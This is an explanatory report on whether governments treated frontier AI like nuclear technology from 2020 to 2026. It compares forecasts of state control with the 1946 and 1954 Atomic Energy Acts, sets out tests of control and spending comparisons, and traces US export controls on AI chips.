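# Did governments treat frontier AI like nuclear technology, 2020 to 2026?

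## Who expected governments to treat AI like nuclear technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and the work of building them. Private companies do most of that work, chiefly in the United States and China. Executives, officials and scholars have often compared frontier AI with nuclear technology, or called the rivalry between the two countries an arms race. From 1942 to 1954 the US government owned the country's atomic industry outright and kept the science secret by law. Anyone who makes either comparison has reason to expect governments to take similar control of AI by taking charge of the laboratories, classifying the results, deciding who may build or release a model, and keeping other countries from getting the means to build one. By December 2026 governments had made enough decisions about AI to test those expectations.

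A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network, first to predict text from the internet and then to follow instructions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Training takes computing power, or compute, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the near future, puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The scenario's fictional company prepares for 10²⁸ by the end of 2025, with data centres equal to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those chips are expensive physical objects from a small number of factories, while the weights are a computer file that a thief can copy. Much of the argument over the nuclear comparison is about which of the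 two a government could really control.

Political scientists use the term *securitization* for the process by which an issue comes to justify exceptional state powers. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). On their account, an issue becomes a security matter when a speaker with some standing declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and an audience accepts the claim. The government can then take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Danger alone is not enough, and a claim that the audience does not accept is only a "securitizing move". A senator can easily make such a move by comparing AI to the bomb. What legislators and officials did afterwards shows whether they accepted the claim.

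### Advice and prediction

Many of the best-known people who compared AI to nuclear technology were giving advice rather than making predictions. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an international authority for the most advanced systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, spoke in favour of the idea the next month. Later that year Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that an equivalent of the IAEA might one day audit AI. None of them forecast that states would create such a body, so if states never do, it will mean that their advice was not followed rather than that they were wrong.

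An advisory body to the US Congress proposed going further. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. All twelve commissioners approved the report. The two specific actions they listed under this heading amount to a procurement programme, which is more modest than the name suggests. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which puts a project's orders ahead of others in suppliers' queues. Neither action would have the state own a laboratory or classify results.

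The scholarly literature also consists mostly of advice. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched two citation databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that draw on the nuclear case to say something about governing AI, then followed up their reference lists. Forty-three works qualified, and Hatz sorted them by the problem they address:

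- the early years of a transformative technology, above all the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the failure of international control after the war;
- international security and strategy, where writers borrow from theories of deterrence and arms racing;
- international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model and the favourite target;
- domestic safety regulation, where the lessons come from nuclear power stations.

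Hatz's main finding is that even writers who think the two technologies are very different find the comparison useful, some for its vocabulary and others for its warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will also seem unfair to its rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. The boldness of the post-war plans also makes it easier for later writers to discuss drastic ones. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but accept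 it for military applications.

The review cannot show how many scholars *expected* nuclear-style control, because Hatz excluded works that made no recommendation for governing AI or reducing its risks, including pure forecasts. The sample also omits critics who dismissed the analogy without examining a nuclear case.

### The predictions and their deadlines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, because it would not leave a decisive military technology to start-ups. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he calls this claim "not normative, but descriptive". He expects the government to step in late and then move very fast, as it did in March 2020, when American officials went within weeks from playing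 down Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP on it. The Manhattan Project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter of 1939, Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. For AI, Aschenbrenner expects a growing consensus among scientists, a few frightening demonstrations and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies inside the laboratories to prompt the government to act. He emphasizes security most, because he thinks no private company can protect its model weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service.

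He gives slightly different dates in different places. In the summary he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and in the body he expects it to be under way by "late 26/27/28". As of December 2026 that period has only just begun, so the absence of a project does not yet refute him. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), a grading of the whole series by a forecaster who disclosed heavy use of AI in the research, marked this prediction "Open" in mid-2026.

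It is harder to decide what would fulfil Aschenbrenner's prediction. He says the project need not be literal nationalization. The companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, or join the government in a venture more or less voluntarily. On a loose reading, a few large defence contracts would prove him right. His more specific predictions are a better test: the leading laboratories merge, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

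Kokotajlo and colleagues, writing in April 2025, gave more exact dates and expected a smaller role for the US government. Their story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China.

| Date | What the forecasters expected | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China's leader starts to nationalize AI research; companies begin sharing their findings | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
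| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly contracts with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| 2026 or 2027 | Officials in Washington ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI | Situational Awareness |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | A US government AGI project is under way | Situational Awareness |
| February 2027 | The president considers nationalizing OpenBrain and holds off; after a theft of weights, military and intelligence staff join its security team | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
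| May 2027 | The Pentagon contract requires security clearances within two months | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| August 2027 | The White House plans, as a contingency, to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| October 2027 | Officials join company managers on a committee that oversees OpenBrain | Kokotajlo and colleagues |

In this story, only China nationalizes anything before October 2027, when the plot splits into two endings. The American president's advisers warn that a takeover would destroy the source of the gains, and the government increases its control by amending a contract that carries the same DX rating the commission had asked for. The Chinese takeover is the only item in the table whose deadline had clearly passed by December 2026.

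*AI 2027* describes much of its scenario as guesswork and says its uncertainty grows sharply after 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's audit of its own scenario, found that measurable quantities advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. If government action depends on AI capability and that pace continued, the committee the scenario expects in October 2027 would form in early 2029. The pace may not hold, and FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm, reports that two of the scenario's authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. FutureSearch's own forecasters had expected superhuman programming later than the scenario did, partly because they thought governments would intervene to slow development, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the government to lead it.

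In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extended the nuclear comparison to deterrence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state came close to dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by bombing data centres, and that fear of this will restrain every state. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their prediction is unclear about timing. They write in the abstract that the idea "already describes" the AI powers' position, in the executive summary that the powers are "already approaching" it, and in the introduction that it "could emerge", and they give no deadline. The rest of the strategy is advice, including tight control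 of chips, which they liken to uranium. They also write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are under way with corporate money, and so concede that the nuclear label by then covered projects that governments did not run.

Other governance researchers answered Aschenbrenner with a forecast of *soft nationalization*, in which the state gains more and more control over private AI companies without taking ownership. Part of their argument was that a takeover would be expensive. The parent companies of several frontier laboratories were each worth more than a trillion dollars, the laboratories were closely integrated with the rest of the business, and Nvidia alone was worth three trillion. They also argued that a government worried about cyberattacks, weapons and what reaches China could achieve its aims through oversight, limits on customers, staff vetting and security rules, and would buy or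 seize a company only as a last resort. One objection is that these obstacles hold only while officials regard AI as an ordinary industry, and that a frightened government would find the money and legal authority for a takeover. The forecast also sets no date and no minimum level of control, so almost any new rule fits it and only an early takeover would prove it wrong.

### The case against the nuclear frame

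Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expected governments to treat AI much more like an ordinary technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" for accidents with civilian AI and propose nuclear power instead. States raced to build warheads but not reactors, because the harm from a careless reactor falls mostly on the country that runs it, and public anger in many of those countries held the industry back. They expect the harm from careless use of AI to fall in the same way, so they see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into it. They favor regulating AI sector by sector, as with cars and aircraft, and point out that American state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024 alone. They openly exclude military AI from their argument, and their passage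 on races also excludes cyberattacks on other countries, though these are the two uses a security agency would consider first.

They also hold that nonproliferation, limiting who can obtain powerful AI, cannot work for long. The knowledge is widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so enforcement would have to keep getting harsher. This claim is about whether control would succeed, and governments could still attempt it.

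Hendrycks and his co-authors disagree with Kapoor and Narayanan about whether AI has anything like uranium. In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no such physical bottleneck and that adversaries can match the best models within months. Hendrycks and his co-authors say chips are that bottleneck. Other researchers in Hatz's review take a middle position: chip production is concentrated enough to give governments leverage, but chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nuclear technology has no equivalent of model weights posted online. Aschenbrenner had expected openly downloadable models to fade, but *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* found that in mid-2026 they were three to six months behind the best closed models. If so, locking up the weights gives a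 government a lead of only months.

The same follow-up essay offers a way to judge how far an intervention departs from normal politics, a question securitization theory leaves vague. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses the legislature through an executive order or emergency declaration. They treat this as a scale, on which they rate export controls on chips as modest and voluntary testing before release, then only a rumoured order, as fairly low. Government approval for every new model would rank much higher. They wrote that policymakers may be forced into extraordinary action if they fail to strengthen society's defences by normal means.

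### Where the bomb and the arms race point in different directions

People who compare AI to the atomic bomb often sound like those who compare it to an arms race, and some, including Aschenbrenner, make both comparisons. But the two lead to different predictions about how a government will treat its own companies. If the technology is dangerous whoever holds it, the state has grounds to monopolise it, or at least to license developers and classify what they learn, all of which slows domestic companies down. If the danger is coming second, the state will want speed. It will remove obstacles for its companies, buy their models for its armed forces and keep the best chips from its rival, and it will see a licence that delays a release by three months as helping that rival.

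The two views lead to much the same foreign policy. Someone who fears the spread of a dangerous technology and someone who wants to win a race would both deny China chips, so chip controls are weak evidence for either view. Secrecy is also ambiguous, because a state in a race has things to hide too. Cases in which a government makes its own companies wait are better evidence of which view it holds.

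In 1942, the American government's wish to control the atomic bomb did not conflict with its wish to build one quickly. Officials feared a German bomb, no company was developing one, and a state monopoly was the fastest way to build it. With AI, companies started first, so a government that wants the technology quickly can buy it from them.

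## What nuclear-style control was, and how it would have looked for AI

The US Army built the atomic bomb in secret between 1942 and 1945. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission a near-total monopoly on atomic energy, and in 1954 it let private companies own reactors under licence. The wartime project and the two statutes show in detail what equally strict state control of AI would have required.

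### The Army project

President Franklin Roosevelt gave the bomb project secret, tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it through a new Manhattan Engineer District, with a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium production at Hanford in Washington State. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the cost to the end of 1946 was $2.2 billion. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project, and in February 1944 their leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque without knowing what it was for.

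The Army relied heavily on private business. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, it hired companies to build and manage its secret towns, and Oak Ridge had about 75,000 residents by 1945. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, a popular history, puts the direct staff at more than 125,000 at the peak. Because turnover was high, some 500,000 people worked on the project at some point.

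### The monopoly of 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which became law on 1 August, replaced the Army's monopoly with a peacetime one. Section 2 created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. A committee of Army and Navy officers advised the commission, and the war and navy secretaries could take a disagreement to the president.

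Section 4 made the commission the "exclusive owner" of the country's plants for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Congress exempted only research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the government's plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Under section 5, the commission also owned the material itself, including any that a private laboratory lawfully produced. The commission compensated the laboratory and could let it keep the material on its premises. Under section 13, an owner who thought the compensation too low could collect half of it and sue for more.

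In section 10, Congress created a legal category called *restricted data*, which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that a document is secret, but restricted data were secret from the moment they existed, whoever produced them, until the commission decided that they were safe to publish. On the plain text, this included a physicist's own calculations, done at home without government money. The government relied on that reading in its 1979 court case against the magazine *The Progressive*.

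Anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe that this would injure the United States or help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Anyone who did so intending to injure the United States could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it. Section 16 set the same maximum penalty for making, owning or exporting fissionable material without authority.

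Section 10 also controlled who could work in the field. It required contractors and licensees to agree in writing to withhold restricted data from anyone until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had approved them. Section 11 barred new patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, revoked existing ones with compensation, and gave inventors 60 days to send the commission a full description of anything new.

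Civilian uses needed a licence under section 7. Before licensing a new use, the commission had to report to the president on the social, political, economic and international effects, and Congress then had 90 days in session to consider the report. No licence could cover an activity that produced fissionable material.

The rules on foreign countries were the simplest. Section 5 banned all exports of fissionable material. Section 10 banned any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out even Britain, a wartime partner in the project. Congress first relaxed the information ban in *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some restricted data to go to other nations.

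### Licensed reactors from 1954

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, enacted on 30 August, ended the U.S. government's monopoly on reactors. A company first needed a construction permit, which set a deadline for finishing the plant (section 185). If the Atomic Energy Commission then found that the plant matched the application, it issued a licence for up to 40 years (section 103). No company under foreign ownership or control could hold a licence. The people who operated the controls needed their own licences (section 107). If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the commission could suspend licences, take back nuclear material or order that a plant be run (section 108).

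Much of the 1946 system survived. The government still owned all the fissionable material, even inside a private reactor (section 52), and companies could own it only after the later Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. The restricted data rules remained, with the same possible death sentence, and Congress added a fine of up to $2,500 for insiders who knowingly disclosed such data to unauthorised people, even if they meant no harm to the country (section 227). The Civil Service Commission took over most background investigations from the FBI. Exports became possible under formal agreements in which the other country promised not to use the material for weapons (section 123). The Act is still in force, and Congress amended it as recently as July 2024.

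### The six tests

Five tests come from the 1946 Act: state ownership, secrecy by law, permission to build or release, state clearance of staff, and control of supply abroad. A sixth, public funding, comes from the Army project, which the government paid for in full. The patent rules don't need a separate test, because Congress used them to support secrecy and ownership. The civilian commission doesn't need one either, because the military could have enforced the same rules.

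A pass means that a government treated frontier AI as the United States treated atomic energy, whether or not that was wise.

| Test | Pass | Partial pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The state owns a leading developer, its model weights or its training clusters | The state holds a minority stake or a veto in a developer, or runs one temporarily | Private owners keep full control |
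| Secrecy by law | Privately produced AI research is secret from the start, and disclosing it is a crime | The state classifies particular facts about private models, or forbids companies to publish some of them | Companies decide what to publish |
| Permission to build or release | Nobody may train or release a frontier model without a licence | The law requires notice, tests or a waiting period, or officials block individual releases | Companies release models when they choose, even if they volunteer for tests |
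| State clearance of staff | Everyone with access to weights or training methods needs a state background check | The state vets or restricts some people who do commercial frontier work | Companies vet their own staff |
| Control of supply abroad | Advanced chips, weights and know-how need a licence for every country, and officials usually refuse | Licences cover some of these items, or some countries | Companies sell to any country not under general sanctions |
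| Public funding | The state pays for most frontier development | A dedicated state programme pays for a substantial minority of it | The state is one customer among many |

A measure fails the test if any defence supplier would face it. An engineer on a classified Pentagon contract needs a clearance whether the product is a language model or a truck, so these clearances are not evidence that the government treated AI differently. Ordinary software purchases and the secrecy of the government's own documents fail for the same reason. Bills and plans do not count until they take effect.

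### A calendar for 2020 to 2026

Adding 78 years to each atomic date moves the start of the Army project from 1942 to 2020, the year OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing a few written examples. The shifted dates are meant for comparison, not as a forecast, since the United States was at war in 1942 and faced no such emergency in 2020.

| AI date | Atomic date | What would have happened |
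|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1942 | The president secretly approves a project. The Army takes charge of work on large language models and moves the best researchers to a closed site |
| 2021 to 2022 | 1943 to 1944 | Contractors build government data centres. Congressional leaders approve the money without knowing its purpose. OpenAI does not launch ChatGPT |
| Mid-2023 | July and August 1945 | The government tests and then uses its first decisive system, and the public learns that the project exists |
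| August 2024 | August 1946 | Congress passes an AI act with state ownership, restricted data, background checks and an export ban |
| January 2025 | January 1947 | A civilian commission takes over from the Army |
| 2026 | 1948 | The monopoly is in full force, and no company sells a frontier model |
| October 2029 | October 1951 | Congress allows some sharing of secrets with other nations |
| August 2032 | August 1954 | Private companies can apply to own large clusters |

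By December 2026 AI would thus have been in the strictest period of control, with almost six years to go before private licensing.

Under an AI version of section 4, the government would have owned every computing cluster large enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Suppose the commission had treated GPT-4 as the equivalent of the bomb and three months as a reasonable time. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, which comes to about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Roughly 6,400 chips could therefore have done the 2 × 10²⁵ operations needed to train GPT-4, and the government would have owned every larger cluster.

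Such a law would have reached well beyond the AI laboratories. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that most of the world's AI computing power probably lies outside the top few developers. Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic would have left most of the capacity in private hands, so the commission would have had to take over the cloud companies' data centres too.

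The government would also have owned the weights of every model above the threshold. A university that lawfully trained such a model might have been allowed to keep a copy for research, on the government's terms. Posting those weights online for anyone to download would have been an illegal export.

Restricted data would have covered training methods, the choice and preparation of training text, the design of large clusters, and ways of running the finished model. Civilian work would have been covered too, because the 1946 definition included power generation and so put civilian uses under the same secrecy as weapons. A graduate student who found a cheaper way to train large models would have possessed restricted data as soon as she wrote the idea down. She would have had 60 days to report it to the commission and could not have patented it. The commission could still have released basic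 research, since its duties under section 10 included encouraging the free exchange of ideas as well as protecting secrets.

The FBI would have had to investigate everyone with access to any of this, including researchers, engineers, and many of the people who operate the data centres and design the chips. The 1946 Act did not explicitly exclude foreigners, but many Chinese researchers would have struggled to pass an inquiry into their "associations" and "loyalty".

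Under the 1946 rules, a private company could not have got a licence to train a frontier model, because only the state was allowed to produce one. The company might have got a licence to use a government model, for example in a hospital, after a report on the social and economic effects and a 90-day wait in Congress. Under the 1954 rules, it could have got a licence to train. It would have applied under oath, obtained a construction permit for the cluster, and waited up to 90 days for the attorney general's advice on competition. Anyone whose interests were affected could have demanded a hearing. After passing inspection, the company would have needed licensed individuals to operate the training run, and the government would have owned the resulting weights.

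### What it would have cost

Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost are close in the dollars of the time. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, and the Congressional Research Service gives $2.2 billion for a period one year longer. The inflation-adjusted estimates differ more because they use different price indexes. Brookings gives $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, while the Congressional Research Service gives $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Adjusted for consumer prices since then, these figures imply a cost of roughly $35 billion to $45 billion in 2026 dollars.

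Manhattan Project spending in the peak year was 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal outlays. The Congressional Research Service dates the peak to 1946, but the monthly figures in Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure* peak in mid-1944, and Brookings also gives 1944. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* starts from the same 0.4% to estimate how much computing power a national project could buy.

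AI companies spend far more. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, expected to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total for the four companies other than SpaceX above $720 billion, nearly three times what they spent two years earlier.

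| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946 | $2.2 billion then, $35 to $45 billion in 2026 dollars | About 0.2% of five years' GDP |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | About $0.9 billion then | 0.4% |
| The same peak share in 2026 | About $130 billion | 0.4% |
| Five companies' capital spending, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | About 2.6% |

The last two rows assume a US economy of about $32 trillion. The comparison somewhat overstates the companies' US spending on AI, because they build all over the world and some of the money goes to warehouses, rockets and ordinary cloud computing, but this isn't enough to explain the gap. At this rate, the five companies spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project every two to three weeks.

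Share of GDP gives the fairest estimate of what a state AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project would have cost. *How much did the Manhattan Project cost?*, from the personal finance site Moneyzine, calculates that the project took 0.18% of American GDP over five years, and that the same share over the five years to 2022 would be about $201 billion. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the state would therefore have spent less on AI in five years than these four companies spent in three months.

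This makes public funding a much harder test to pass than it was in the 1940s. To pay for half of the five companies' 2026 spending, the government would have needed over $400 billion, about two-fifths of what it spends on defence. Funding half of the spending on frontier models alone would have taken less, since much of the computing power is used for other things. A government could pass any of the other tests, except ownership, for far less money.

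### Whether the benchmark is fair

Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer the comparison with nuclear power, might object that these tests compare AI policy with the strictest years of nuclear policy. From 1954, nuclear power was a regulated private industry. A government that licensed AI companies as it licenses reactor operators would be treating AI like nuclear technology, even if it owned none of it.

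The objection is right about ownership and funding. The 1954 Act let companies own reactors, though not the fuel, and Congress headed section 169 "No Subsidy". A government that copied the Act for AI would only partly pass the ownership test and might fail the funding test. The change matters much less for the other tests. Permission became more elaborate, with separate approvals for the plant, its operation and its operators. Secrecy and clearance loosened gradually, as the commission declassified reactor data and fewer people needed access to what remained secret. The Act opened exports only to countries that had signed an agreement, and it did so long before the main exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. A country where companies can train a model without a licence, publish the method and hire anyone they like also falls well short of the 1954 standard.

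Another objection concerns the material. An atomic bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both take enormous plants to produce. According to Brookings, Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the material, accounted for 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, accounted for 4%. A government that owned the plants controlled the weapon, but no government could recover the copies of a model's weights once people had downloaded them.

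Advanced chips are the nearest counterpart to plutonium, as Hendrycks and his co-authors argue, but restricting them is less effective because the number needed for a given result keeps falling. If better methods halved the computation needed to train a model like GPT-4 every year, the commission would have to halve its 6,400-chip threshold just as often, and after five years it would be confiscating clusters of 200 chips. The amount of plutonium in a bomb never fell nearly that fast.

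The difference makes nuclear-style control of AI harder to enforce, which may be a good reason for a government not to attempt it, but the tests still apply. In 1946 Congress relied on more than the scarcity of plutonium. It also tried to control ideas, which anyone can copy as easily as a file, through criminal penalties and background checks. A legislature could apply both to AI research without controlling chips.

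## Controls on selling AI chips abroad

In 1946 Congress banned all exports of fissionable material. The closest American policy has come to that with AI is a series of export controls on advanced chips, which officials have rewritten almost every year since 2022. Under export controls, a seller needs a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list and issues the licences.

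### The 2022 limit and the chips built around it

In late August 2022, US officials told Nvidia and AMD that certain chips would need a licence for China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's note to clients. A general rule followed on 7 October, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Officials said they would refuse most licence applications by default, and they gave weapons as a main reason. They wrote that China's military was using advanced computers to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones. The bureau treated the chips as tools for designing nuclear weapons and did not argue that AI itself was comparable to such weapons.

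A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on this measure:

performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. BIS gave the example of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16, which both give 4,800 when speed is counted in trillions. Sellers had to use the highest speed they advertised, excluding the gain some chips get from skipping zeros.

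The rule also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. But BIS exempted *deemed exports* from the new chip licence requirement. A deemed export is giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export. Nvidia therefore had no reason under the new requirement to screen its foreign engineers.

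Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip of the time, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 4,992, just above the performance limit. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a slower link to other chips, at 400 gigabytes a second. It also slowed the link on the much faster H100 to make the H800. The rule covered only chips that exceeded the limits on both performance and link speed, so the H800 was legal at more than three times the performance limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

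BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed condition and renamed the performance measure "total processing performance" (TPP), according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It also added a test of *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match a restricted one, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the new rule, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Officials told reporters that the density test would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Dropping the link-speed condition was already enough to cover both.

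For data-centre chips BIS added a lower band, which began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters could sell some chips in this band after notifying BIS, under an exception that Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes. Nvidia's published specifications give these results:

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Density | Link, GB/s | Memory speed, GB/s |
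|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision, in which BIS set limits based only on arithmetic performance. The chip's TPP is less than half the 4,800 limit and 1.3% below 2,400, where the lower band began, and its density is 9% below 3.2. Nvidia cut the arithmetic performance to 15% of the H100's but restored the fast link and gave the chip faster memory than the H100 has. Training a model depends mostly on arithmetic, but a finished model producing text spends much of its time reading its weights from memory, so the H20 could rival the H100 at that job.

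The revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also extended the licence requirement beyond China to several dozen other countries, though officials would normally approve sales to those not under an American arms embargo. It applied the same requirement to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were, to stop them from setting up data centres abroad.

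### A worldwide licence that nobody enforced

President Joe Biden's administration went much further in its last week, announcing the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). Exporting advanced chips or the unpublished weights of certain models to any country would require a licence (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework*, 2025).

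Exceptions divided countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Each remaining country, including India, Israel and Poland, had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, in total through 2027. Large data-centre companies could get approval to exceed that limit if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries.

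The clause on weights covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times the number estimated for GPT-4. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, another Wiley alert, describes an exception that allowed exports of weights to companies headquartered in allied countries. Officials would normally refuse exports to other destinations. The clause did not cover weights published for anyone to download, so a company could legally make its weights available in China by publishing them. It also did not cover unpublished models weaker than the best published one.

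Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and America's partners, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS deleted most of it, including the entry for weights, only in November 2026, so it stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. No company ever needed a licence under the weights entry. The government next applied export law to models themselves in the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models.

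### Licences for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20, because of the chip's memory and link speeds. Nvidia warned investors that it would lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer sell. In July it said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars any fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, partly because Beijing was discouraging purchases, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

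On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a 25% share. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications for China case by case if a chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit a product already on sale.

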